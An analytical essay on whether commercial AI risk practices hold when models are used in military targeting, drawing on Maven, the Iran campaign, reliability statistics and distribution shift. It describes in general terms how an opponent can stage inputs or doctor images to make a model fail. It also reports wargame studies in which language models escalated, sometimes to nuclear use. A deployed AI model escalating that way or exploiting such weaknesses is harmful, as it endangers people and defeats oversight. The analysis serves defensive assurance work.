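# When commercial AI risk practices meet an adversary: benign data, tolerable failure and vendor updates in contested high-stakes deployment

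## How companies manage AI risk, and what changes when there is an opponent

Companies that sell artificial intelligence generally manage its risks by testing each new model on data that resemble ordinary use, releasing it, watching for failures and shipping corrections. Much of this approach comes from the wider software industry, and it works reasonably well for most customers. Since late 2024, though, commercial models have also been used in military targeting systems, where wrong answers can help to kill someone and an opposing force has reason to cause them. Whether the commercial practices still justify confidence there depends on their assumptions about data, failure and the supplier.

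### Training, testing and running a model

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which the developer sets by training. Software gives the function a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next fragment (a word or part of one) with the real one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the real one more probable. It repeats this over trillions of fragments, many of them from the web. Later, people and increasingly other models grade whole answers, and the developer adjusts the numbers again to make high-scoring answers more likely. A model that finds vehicles in satellite photographs is trained in much the same way, with labelled pictures instead of text.

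Developers find out how a finished model behaves mostly by trying it, because nobody writes down the rules it follows and they cannot be checked line by line. Developers usually hold some data back from training, run the model on those data and count the errors. The result predicts the error rate in use, provided the data in use come from the same source as the held-back data.

A model's numbers normally stay fixed after training until the developer changes them. Most customers never hold a copy of the model. Their software sends a question to the supplier's computers and gets an answer back. The supplier also gives the model standing instructions and runs filters that block certain requests. It can change any of these, or replace the model, without the customer doing anything.

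### From benchmark to patch

Suppose a company has trained a new chat model and wants to sell it to law firms, shops and government offices. It first runs benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and compares the score with those of its older models and its competitors. Next, in a step called red-teaming, staff and hired outsiders try to make the model do harm, such as explaining how to make a nerve agent, and the company trains the model against whatever they find. A usage policy lists what customers may not do and lets the company close their accounts for violations. The company often releases the model to a small share of users first, then widens access if complaints stay rare. Once the model is in use, the company monitors it with software that scans traffic for forbidden uses and a button that lets users flag bad answers.

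Suppose a lawyer notices that the model has invented a court case and reports it. Engineers find that the model tends to do this when a question names an obscure statute. The company rewrites the model's standing instructions that week or retrains the model over the following months, and every customer gets the fix, including those who never had the problem.

Working this way is reasonable because no test covers everything that millions of people will ask. Some faults will only appear in use, and a longer wait before release would delay a useful product without finding them. This reasoning depends heavily on users being like the lawyer, who noticed the mistake, wanted the company to know about it, and lost only an afternoon.

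### What the frameworks ask for, and what they leave to the deployer

One of several published frameworks for managing AI risk is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in 2023. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The map function is the most relevant to new settings. Its items, reproduced in *National Security Addition to the NIST AI RMF Playbook* (Elluru, Howell and Garris, 2023), call for an organisation to document what a system is for, who will use it and where, what its designers assumed, and how much risk the organisation will tolerate, an amount it sets for itself. NIST lists security among the characteristics of a trustworthy system, so attack falls within the framework. But Elluru and colleagues, writing for a national security think tank, added more direct questions,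 such as in what specific ways an adversary may try to exploit or disrupt the system.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard also from 2023, covers the company more than the product. An organisation that follows it sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets the standard. The certificate is evidence of an orderly process, but a buyer can't use it to work out how often a particular model will be wrong in a particular setting.

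The largest laboratories have written safety frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These list dangerous capabilities, such as real help with biological weapons, and commit the company to test for them and to strengthen its safeguards when a model comes close. The frameworks mainly address harm that a model might do, or help someone do, to the rest of the world, and they do not cover whether it can tell a missile launcher from a decoy.

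This leaves the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, with the large job of finding out whether the system works well enough for its particular task, setting and users, and for others around it. The Joint AI Center, then the Pentagon's AI office, saw this difficulty while NIST was still preparing its framework. In its *AI Risk Management Framework Initial Draft* comments to NIST, the office objected to the idea that AI mostly affects the general public. For military systems, it wrote, the people affected are the operators and soldiers, and a system that cannot carry out its mission is already doing harm. It wanted the framework to aim for use where there is "justified confidence" that a system works as intended, rather than for widespread use. It also pointed to advice that buyers should write access to data, design documents and test results into their contracts, because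 they have less room to change things after deployment.

### Contested environments and high stakes

A contested environment is a setting in which an opponent observes the system, gains from its failure and changes behaviour to cause that failure. All three conditions are needed, because someone who cannot observe the system, even indirectly, cannot learn what breaks it, and someone with nothing to gain has no reason to try. Someone who never changes behaviour can be treated in testing as a fixed part of the environment. A setting is high-stakes when a single failure can kill people or do similar harm that cannot be undone later.

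An opponent, unlike bad luck, seeks out a model's weak spots. Suppose a model misreads about one in ten thousand ordinary photographs. An opponent who finds one of the scenes it misreads, and can stage that scene again, may make the same model fail nearly every time, even though its test score has not changed.

A person who misuses a chat model, for example by coaxing it into writing a fraudulent email, wants it to work for a purpose the supplier forbids, while an opponent wants it to fail the person who relies on it. The techniques overlap, so red-teaming for misuse can help somewhat against opponents, but a model that refuses every forbidden request can still mistake a bus for a rocket launcher.

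A setting can be dangerous without being contested. Surgery is high-stakes, but everyone in the room wants the operation to succeed, and a patient's anatomy does not change to exploit weaknesses in the software. A hospital can therefore measure an error rate in a trial and have some reason to expect it to hold for similar patients. Contested settings with low stakes are also common. Spammers rewrite their messages until the filter lets them through, but each missed message does little harm, and the company can correct the filter the next day. Commercial practice has a long record of handling danger and opponents separately, but settings that combine them are harder to manage.

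Put next to that case, the practices of the previous pages rest on three assumptions:

1. The data are benign: what the system meets in training and in use resembles what its makers expected, and nobody has arranged it to make the system fail.
2. Failures can be learned from: they are cheap enough to bear and visible enough to correct before they add up to serious harm.
3. The vendor manages updates: the supplier can decide what changes and when, and each change leaves the customer's system at least as fit for its task as before.

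### Commercial models in military use

Much military AI use is office work, where these assumptions are about as safe as in any large company. In December 2025 the US Defense Department, now also called the War Department, opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026, with clearance for sensitive but unclassified data. Officials described uses for ChatGPT in planning, logistics, administration and travel forms.

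The portal has grown fast. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reported 1.3 million users after five months. According to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026), a senior official, James Mazol, said on 22 September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them almost every day. By his count, roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before the present administration. The same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure, also citing a top official. The two figures conflict, so the safest reading is that about half the workforce or more has used the portal.

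On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies to run their products on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Before that, only one frontier AI vendor had authorisation for the most highly classified networks (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*).

By then, a commercial language model had already been used in war. The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, grew out of a 2017 project to sort through drone footage. It now combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and intercepted communications, proposes targets, matches them with weapons and units, and helps assess the damage. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Anthropic's model Claude became part of the system in late 2024.

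On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, described as nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. At that rate, a fault that took a week to correct, which is quick by commercial standards, would have lasted through about 2,400 targets.

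It is less clear how much of this Claude did. The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), a reprint of Washington Post reporting, cited three people familiar with Maven who said that the system, with Claude embedded in it, was helping with real-time targeting and ranking targets. According to The Decoder's summary of the Post's account, the system suggested hundreds of targets and gave precise coordinates. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, as an add-on that linked Maven's other modules and made them easier to operate but did not itself recommend targets. The first account depends on unnamed sources, and the second is partly an inference from the age of Maven's parts, many of which are older than any language model. Neither settles Claude's exact share in any one strike, but both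 place it between the intelligence and the people who acted on it.

On the first day, a US missile also hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed at least 156 people, most of them children. The preliminary inquiry found that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and that US intelligence records did not show that it had been separated from the base about a decade earlier. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Other reports mention over-reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. On present evidence, this high-stakes failure resulted from outdated records and not from anything an opponent did.

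Maven has since stopped using Claude, after Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the terms of its use. On 10 September the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that all the Maven work had moved to other suppliers months before, and that its users now had ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and the Marine Corps expanded its licences on 1 October. In late November Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running the programme (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

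Iran is a real opponent. O'Connor wrote that it was still striking US forces in the region nine months into the war, and it has good reason to study how those forces choose their targets. It can do part of this without spying. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, observed that the model used in the strikes was the same one that drafts marketing emails. Anyone who can get an account can therefore experiment on something close to it, though government versions may behave differently. These accounts show that Iran has a motive to deceive Maven and some of the means, but none describes an Iranian attempt to do so.

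In this case, the Pentagon must do the job that the frameworks leave to the deployer. Kane and Chaudhry argue that it relies on vendors' benchmarks and lacks the staff and methods to run its own. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI safety, and the article calls for more testing money, so readers may want to discount its tone a little. Its distinction between two kinds of approval still holds. An authority to operate, the official permission to run a system on a government network, follows a review of whether the program would endanger that network. It takes a separate test to establish whether the program does what its vendor claims, and under what conditions it stops doing so.

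## What an assurance argument needs in order to hold in a new setting

Assurance means giving justified confidence, through argument and evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. This requires finding out what the system does and where it stops doing it. The Pentagon's AI office works with a similar definition. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) ask for confidence in a system "while operating within its defined scope". The qualification matters because no system is dependable under all conditions (National Research Council, *Software for Dependable Systems*, 2007), and a buyer cannot check a claim that doesn't state its conditions.

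### Claim, threshold, evidence and conditions

An assurance argument combines a claim, a threshold, evidence and a set of operating conditions. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the example of a company that wants a model to answer customers who dispute their bills. The company will accept a particular version only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of these conversations go seriously wrong, for instance because the model gives false billing advice or reveals private data. The claim is that this version handles billing disputes acceptably, and the threshold is 2.5%. The evidence is a set of graded test conversations, and the operating conditions are the customers and the mix of questions they ask.

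The argument transfers to a new setting if the evidence still supports the claim there. Suppose an army buys the same model to summarise intercepted messages. The test conversations provide very little evidence of how it handles soldiers' slang, a 2.5% rate of serious error may now be far too high, and some of the messages may come from people who want the army to intercept them. The model might still do the job well, but the army needs new evidence to justify believing so.

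Civilian experience can still be very useful. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, note that engineers in car-making and energy often work to dependability requirements as demanding as those of defence. They ask what an armed force must add, test or harden before it can trust civilian technology in contested conditions that its developers never had in mind.

### From an average to a worst case

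Let $P$ be the test distribution, meaning which inputs occur in the tests and how often. For each input $x$, let the loss $\ell(x)$ be 1 if the model fails on it and 0 if it does not. The average loss is then

$$L(P) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ell(x)$$

$L(P)$ is the total frequency, under $P$, of the inputs on which the model fails. Zhao uses essentially this formula, which comes from the engineering of emergency shutdown systems, but replaces $P$ with the frequencies of real use, called the operational profile. If the tests match the profile, $L(P)$ is the failure rate that users will see.

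In a new setting the inputs follow a different distribution $Q$, and the average becomes $L(Q) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\ell(x)$. The unchanged model fails on the same inputs as before, but those inputs may appear more often. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Even with no adversary, a user whose questions were nine-tenths the easier kind would get correct answers about 87% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%.

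An opponent gets to choose $Q$, within limits. Let $A$ be the set of all the distributions that the opponent can bring about, which one can call the opponent's reach. What matters to the defender is now the worst loss in that set:

$$\max_{Q \in A} L(Q)$$

A low average loss does not limit the worst loss. For the model that misreads one photograph in ten thousand, $L(P)$ is 0.0001, but if the opponent can stage one of the misread scenes at will, $A$ contains a distribution with all its weight on that scene, and the worst loss is 1. Even if the developer fixed other faults until the average fell to one in a million, the worst loss would still be 1 as long as the opponent could stage a single failing scene.

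The average becomes informative again once something limits the opponent. If the opponent can make no scene more than $k$ times as common as it was in the tests, then $L(Q)$ is at most $k$ times $L(P)$. If $k$ is 100, a failure rate of 0.01% can rise to at most 1%. If the opponent controls 5% of the inputs and the rest still resemble the tests, the failure rate can rise to slightly over 5%. Testing on ordinary data cannot reveal either limit, so both have to come from a threat model, which describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Altering a finished model's inputs gives the opponent more control over $Q$, and altering its training data can also change $\ell$ by creating new failures.

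An organisation can easily leave this work undone. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that checks the software for known vulnerabilities and a safety board that checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both approve the system, but neither has tested it with a doctored image.

Rare software faults can matter much more when an opponent can trigger them deliberately. Zhao recounts an old study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A commercial developer is therefore right to leave the rare ones for later. But an opponent who learns what triggers a 5,000-year fault can cause the failure immediately and repeatedly. Zhao separates reliability claims from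 security claims, which need their own threat analysis.

### How many clean tests a threshold takes

Engineers have long written down risk thresholds. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. A typical safety function, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor, is idle most of the time but must work when needed. Its level limits how often it may fail when needed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) uses these levels to illustrate a proper risk threshold. The last column of the table below adds the number of tests needed to show that a system meets the loosest requirement of each level.

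| Level | Allowed probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the function reduces risk | Clean, independent trials needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | about 30,000 |

The trial numbers come from the "rule of three". If a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of that length would happen less than one time in twenty. About 300 clean trials therefore support an upper bound of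 1%, and about 30,000 support 0.01%. If one trial fails, supporting the 1% bound takes about 475 trials instead of 300.

If someone had checked a model's work on all 13,000 targets of the Iran campaign and found no mistakes, that record would support a failure rate of about 0.023%. This rate meets SIL 3 but not SIL 4, and the record would not have been complete until the bombing ended.

Some reliability requirements are far too strict to verify by testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system, such as one that controls an aircraft, whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in ten billion hours, so a tester would wait more than 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years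 with 10,000 copies. Finding and removing faults one at a time does not solve this problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the debugging record of a real program and estimated that the last of the 23 faults to be removed would take some 340,000 years to appear.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that if a tester knows nothing about a system beforehand and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. Someone who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must either observe a billion failure-free hours or have very good reasons for confidence before the test begins. The paper also analyses the test record of a command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the system's average time between failures grew less than fourfold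 while total testing time grew almost twelvefold, because the common faults had appeared early and only the rare ones were left.

These results don't rule out testing a targeting aid to a SIL. The worst of Butler and Finelli's figures concern software that handles ten inputs a second, and they calculated that a system with one input a month could pass the same requirement after 16 days of fast testing. Littlewood and Strigini's retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), rejects the idea that they had set a fixed numerical limit. They wrote that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, and that the doubts had shifted to other matters, such as whether the procedure that marks answers right or wrong can be trusted. A current language model can answer 30,000 questions quickly. For a model that looks for launchers under camouflage nets, the main expense is establishing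 what was really under the net in each of 30,000 cases.

### Where the rule of three stops working

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from real use, and that the tested system is the one people will use.

Tests can be less independent than they look. Suppose 300 test photographs come from ten drone flights, and the light and weather on each flight determine whether the model works. The tester has ten independent trials, not 300, and ten trials without a failure only support a failure rate below about 26%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that failures in ordinary software also tend to cluster. The surroundings may keep supplying inputs that the software handles badly, or one failure may corrupt its memory and cause the next. They also found that if an assessor starts with too little confidence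 in a system, a long record without failures eventually lowers that confidence, possibly because tests that keep repeating one another would produce the same record. An opponent makes failures in use dependent too, by repeating whatever worked the first time.

Trials from the wrong source are a separate problem, which more trials can't fix. Thirty thousand failure-free tests on clear summer photographs give a very precise bound on the failure rate, but only for clear summer photographs. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure how much harder one environment was. Language models make this more difficult because they can react to differences that a person would ignore. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only the prompt's format, not its meaning, moved LLaMA-2-13B's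 accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That model is old and small, and newer ones may well be steadier, but a tester would have to show it.

A new version also needs its own evidence. Most corrections help, but a bad one can add a fault worse than the one it removes, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except to run the corrected program for a long time without failure. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety evaluation of British military systems continues after release, until the system is retired. Some of the old evidence can carry over. Salako and Zhao describe statistical methods for using a system's past record in a new situation, provided there is reason to believe that the system will do no worse there. That belief is hard to justify in a contested environment, because an opponent is working to make the system do worse.

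### Khlaaf and Myers West's case against the laboratories

Khlaaf, a safety engineer, and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that AI laboratories have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering without its substance, and that the military should not accept the result. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Someone has to decide how safe is safe enough before anyone can show that a system is. Chauncey Starr, who helped to found risk analysis in the nuclear industry, thought that in a democracy engineers should measure a risk and leave it to others to decide whether to accept it.
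2. Evidence of safety has to concern a particular use in a particular environment. Aviation regulators certify an aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, and they have no general test for vehicles.
3. Laboratories mostly offer general benchmarks and red-teaming. A score on puzzles does not show how well a model will pick out targets, and red-teamers who don't know the use cannot tell which failures would matter.
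4. What the laboratories call "safety cases" do not fill the gap. Traditionally a safety case is a structured argument that a system meets a target which somebody has already set. Google DeepMind's framework uses one to help set the target, and claims such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" have no number attached.
5. Neural networks cannot handle tasks outside their training data, and war keeps producing new situations.

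They conclude that laboratory evaluations cannot show that a model meets defence thresholds, and that a military that relies on these evaluations lets companies decide how many deaths are acceptable.

The premises about particular uses and general benchmarks seem right and follow almost directly from the formulas above. A benchmark score is an average over a $P$ that nobody chose to resemble a battlefield. The complaint about safety cases is also fair as a point about what the term means. But the laboratories did not write their frameworks with targeting in mind, so the complaint applies mainly to anyone who offers or accepts those frameworks as evidence about targeting.

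The premise about new situations is too strong, since current models solve many problems unlike anything in their training data. The argument needs only the weaker premise that nobody knows the failure rate in untested situations.

The actual thresholds for defence are harder to settle. Khlaaf and Myers West treat them as long established and strict, but Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones. A military needs sophisticated technology to protect it from the enemy, so it gives up some of the protection from faults that simple, conservative designs provide. The Pentagon made a similar trade in its January 2026 AI strategy, which treats moving too slowly as the greater risk, according to Semafor's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (2026). A government rather than a laboratory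 made this choice, but a preference for speed does not give testers a numerical target. The SILs also prove less than a table of percentages suggests. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about how dependable a system is when it has been built using the practices recommended for its level.

Khlaaf went further in 2025, telling DefenseScoop that the commercial models from four companies with new Pentagon contracts would probably not meet standard defence thresholds, judging by their published results. This is a stronger claim than saying nobody has shown the models would pass, and there is less evidence for it. The Brennan Center cites reports that in 2024 Maven's algorithms could identify a tank about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow, which would be well short of even SIL 1. But those figures are two years old, they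 concern image recognition rather than language models, and failing to identify a tank is a different kind of failure from bombing a bus. The public evidence supports the claim that nobody has shown the models would pass, but it doesn't settle whether they would fail.

### Three replies

Defenders of military AI often say that the fair comparison is with human performance. Analysts get tired and misread photographs, and the strike on the school in Minab apparently began with records that people had failed to update. If a model makes fewer mistakes than the staff it assists, refusing to use it could lead to more deaths. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this reasoning for surgical robots because surgeons are known to make many errors, so even a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. Khlaaf and Myers West reject the comparison because AI systems fail differently from people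 and less predictably.

That difference alone doesn't seem enough to discard the comparison, because a family in the wrong building dies either way, but it does affect how to make the comparison. A hundred analysts make somewhat different mistakes, so a decoy that fools one may not fool the next, whereas a decoy that fools one copy of a model generally fools every copy. A model could therefore do better than the analysts on average and still do worse once an opponent is involved. A fair test would give the same opponent the same time and money to deceive both, and then compare their worst results.

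Another reply is that these models support decisions and do not control weapons. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) describes AI's role in the Iran war as help with planning. If people check each proposal, the model can meet a looser threshold. This is correct in principle, and Zhao likewise holds that the requirement for a component should depend on the system around it, including its safeguards. If a model proposes a wrong target once in a hundred times, and reviewers catch nine out of ten of those errors, one proposal in a thousand is a wrong target that gets through.

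The multiplication works only if the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the model's, and engineers have wrongly assumed independence before. In the 1980s, they thought it promising to have separate teams write versions of a program and let the versions vote. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 such versions, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict, partly, it seems, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Similarly, a doctored image that fools the model may also fool the reviewer. The review can also weaken over time. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that turning complicated judgements into scores steers commanders towards the machine's choice.

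Errors can also build up along the chain from intelligence to strike. If each of five steps is right 99% of the time, about one case in twenty contains an error. Khlaaf and Myers West give the example of an Israeli algorithm that estimated how many civilians were in an area from mobile phone data, but did not account for phones that were switched off or children who had none. A reviewer who saw only the final estimate would have had little chance of noticing the omission.

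The third reply is that some of the warnings are exaggerated. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) calls several claims about AI safety "overblown", a criticism directed more at studies of escalation than at Khlaaf and Myers West's argument. In one of those studies, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), language models played eight nations in a 14-day crisis. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and in a few cases to nuclear weapons.

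Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated a simplified version of the game with one small model, Mistral-7B. Making the model's word choice much less random cut the average escalation score by 48%. Adding a short instruction to think about de-escalation first cut it by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. They concluded that calls to restrict such models were premature, because the alarming results came from models that nobody had configured for the task.

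This is a good argument that results from one configuration may not hold for another. It also applies to the paper's own results, which, as the paper acknowledges, come from ten games per setting with a single model and a single starting scenario. Scores still rose over the 14 days under every setting, only more slowly. The other nations in the game were copies of the same model, and none was instructed to find out what would make it ignore its advice. The Council's article is equally critical of vendors who oversell their products, and it recommends that the Pentagon test their claims independently, with its own technical staff, before relying on them.

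## Data that differ from the tests without anyone intending it

Treating data as benign means assuming that the inputs a system receives in use resemble those in its tests, and that nobody chooses inputs to make it fail. A snowstorm can make the first assumption false without an adversary, so it is worth checking how well that assumption holds before considering an adversary.

In much commercial use, the data a system receives closely resemble the data it was tested on, and the company can check this. A shop whose chatbot answers questions about deliveries can grade a sample of last month's conversations, and next month's will probably be similar. An army preparing for its next war can't sample data from that war in advance. It has exercises, archived footage and reports of other countries' wars, any of which may differ from the war it ends up fighting.

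### Snow, rare launchers and borrowed trucks

Let $x$ be an input, such as an aerial photograph of an object, and $y$ its correct label, such as "tank". Distribution shift means that pairs of $x$ and $y$ occur with different probabilities in use than in training and testing.

In an input shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the picture, stays the same. For example, a tank covered in snow should still be labeled a tank, but a model trained on desert footage has seen few pictures like it.

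In a class-frequency shift, the class frequencies $P(y)$ change, but the members of each class look the same as before. For example, missile launchers might make up a fifth of the objects in a test set, because the testers wanted plenty of them, but only one in several hundred objects in real countryside.

A concept shift changes $P(y \mid x)$. When an army starts moving ammunition in ordinary delivery trucks, the same picture of a truck may need a different label. The school in Minab seems to have been the reverse case, since the building had changed from military to civilian use but US records kept the old label.

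The formula for the average loss $L(Q)$ can account for snow and rare launchers, which change only how often each input appears. It can't account for the truck, where the model's answer goes from right to wrong although neither the model nor the picture has changed. Real shifts are often mixed. For example, winter changes both how vehicles look and how many are on the road.

### When targets are rare

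Suppose a detector finds 95% of targets and falsely flags 2% of other objects. The table shows its results on 20,000 objects, first with the mix of targets and other objects in a typical test set, then with a mix closer to that of open country.

| | 20% are targets | 0.5% are targets |
|---|---|---|
| Targets present | 4,000 | 100 |
| Targets flagged | 3,800 | 95 |
| Other objects flagged | 320 | 398 |
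| Share of alarms that are right | 92% | 19% |
| Share of all objects classified correctly | 97.4% | 98.0% |

The detector's accuracy on each type of object is the same in both columns, but in open country four out of five alarms are false. Its overall accuracy rises slightly there, because more of the objects are of the type it classifies more accurately. A buyer who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the system had improved.

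In general, if the detector finds a share $s$ of targets, falsely flags a share $f$ of everything else, and targets make up a share $\pi$ of all objects, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

When $\pi$ is small, $f$ matters far more than $s$. To get back to 92% in open country, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.04%. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate that low takes about 7,500 consecutive non-targets with no false alarms.

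A frequency of 0.5% is plausible. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) cut aerial photographs into squares 14 metres across. About 6% of the squares from DOTA, a widely used public collection, contained a car. In photographs of Utah, under 1% did, and missile launchers are presumably much rarer than cars.

This shift is the easiest to deal with, because someone who knows roughly how rare targets are can do the calculation in advance. The operators can also raise the detector's threshold for flagging a target, though it will then miss more of them. But the correction works only if $s$ and $f$ stay the same in the new place, and they often don't.

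### Maven's accuracy and the Air Force's missile test

The best-known accuracy figures for a military system in service come from evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which Bloomberg reported in 2024. Human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. Maven's accuracy reportedly fell to 30% in snow during the same period. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's story, Maven was trained heavily on desert scenes, and its success rate dropped in other surroundings.

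These numbers are useful because people and software were given the same evaluations, which is rare in public reporting. But the published accounts don't give the number of images, explain what counted as correct, or include a figure for the analysts in snow. The missing snow figure matters a lot because people may struggle there too. Mokayed, Sozos and colleagues (2023), in *Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)*, filmed cars from drones in northern Sweden and noted that even people find them hard to see against snow. More training may help a detector that fails because snow is unfamiliar, but not one that fails because snow covers the vehicle. If the analysts' score also halved in snow, Maven's desert training would explain only a small part of the drop.

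The figures are also more than two years old. Kane and Chaudhry describe them as the most recent public test data, and no published record shows how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were right. The figures reasonably support the claim that the system was sensitive to its surroundings in 2024, but they are poor evidence of its current accuracy.

An Air Force experiment that became public in 2021 had the additional problem of overconfidence. Major General Daniel Simpson described it in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article. An experimental program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It then received data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost straight above. It was right about 25% of the time but rated its confidence at 90%.

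A system is well calibrated if about 90 of every 100 answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration matters because a natural safeguard is to accept confident answers and send doubtful ones to a person. If this program's scores were all near 90%, a rule that referred everything below 80% would have caught almost none of its errors.

The story has become a standard warning, but it rests on one general's spoken remarks, which gave no sample size. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell from his account which change hurt performance. Air Force Times later described the 25% as the result "in real conditions", but Simpson was talking about a test.

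*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a National Academies report for the Air Force, concludes that models cannot reliably detect when an input is unlike their training data. That is a general reason to expect the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. The report's examples of data shift include some that an operator might never notice, such as dirt building up on a sensor or an update to the sensor's software.

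### Radar networks that recognise the field

Researchers have measured these effects most carefully in radar recognition. A synthetic aperture radar builds a detailed image from echoes it collects while the aircraft or satellite carrying it moves. It works at night and through cloud, but its images don't look much like photographs, and a small change of viewpoint can alter them a great deal.

Since the 1990s the main public benchmark has been MSTAR, a US Air Force collection of radar images of ten military vehicles. Under its "standard operating conditions", a network is trained on images taken looking down at 17 degrees and tested on images taken at 15 degrees. Good networks now score about 99%. Performance often drops under "extended operating conditions", which involve larger changes, such as to the angle, the sensor or the vehicle's equipment. The survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic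 Target Recognition* (2025) gives a physical reason, that radar echoes depend on details such as the angle of view, moving parts and nearby cover, and adds that networks may also rely on patterns that exist only in one dataset.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle*, tested for such patterns by blanking out the middle of every MSTAR image, which removed the vehicle and left only a thin frame of the ground around it. A modern network trained on these frames identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Researchers had warned since 2004 that the ground around each vehicle in MSTAR identifies it. With the whole image, the same network scored 99.1%, but that score doesn't show how much the network relied on the ground.

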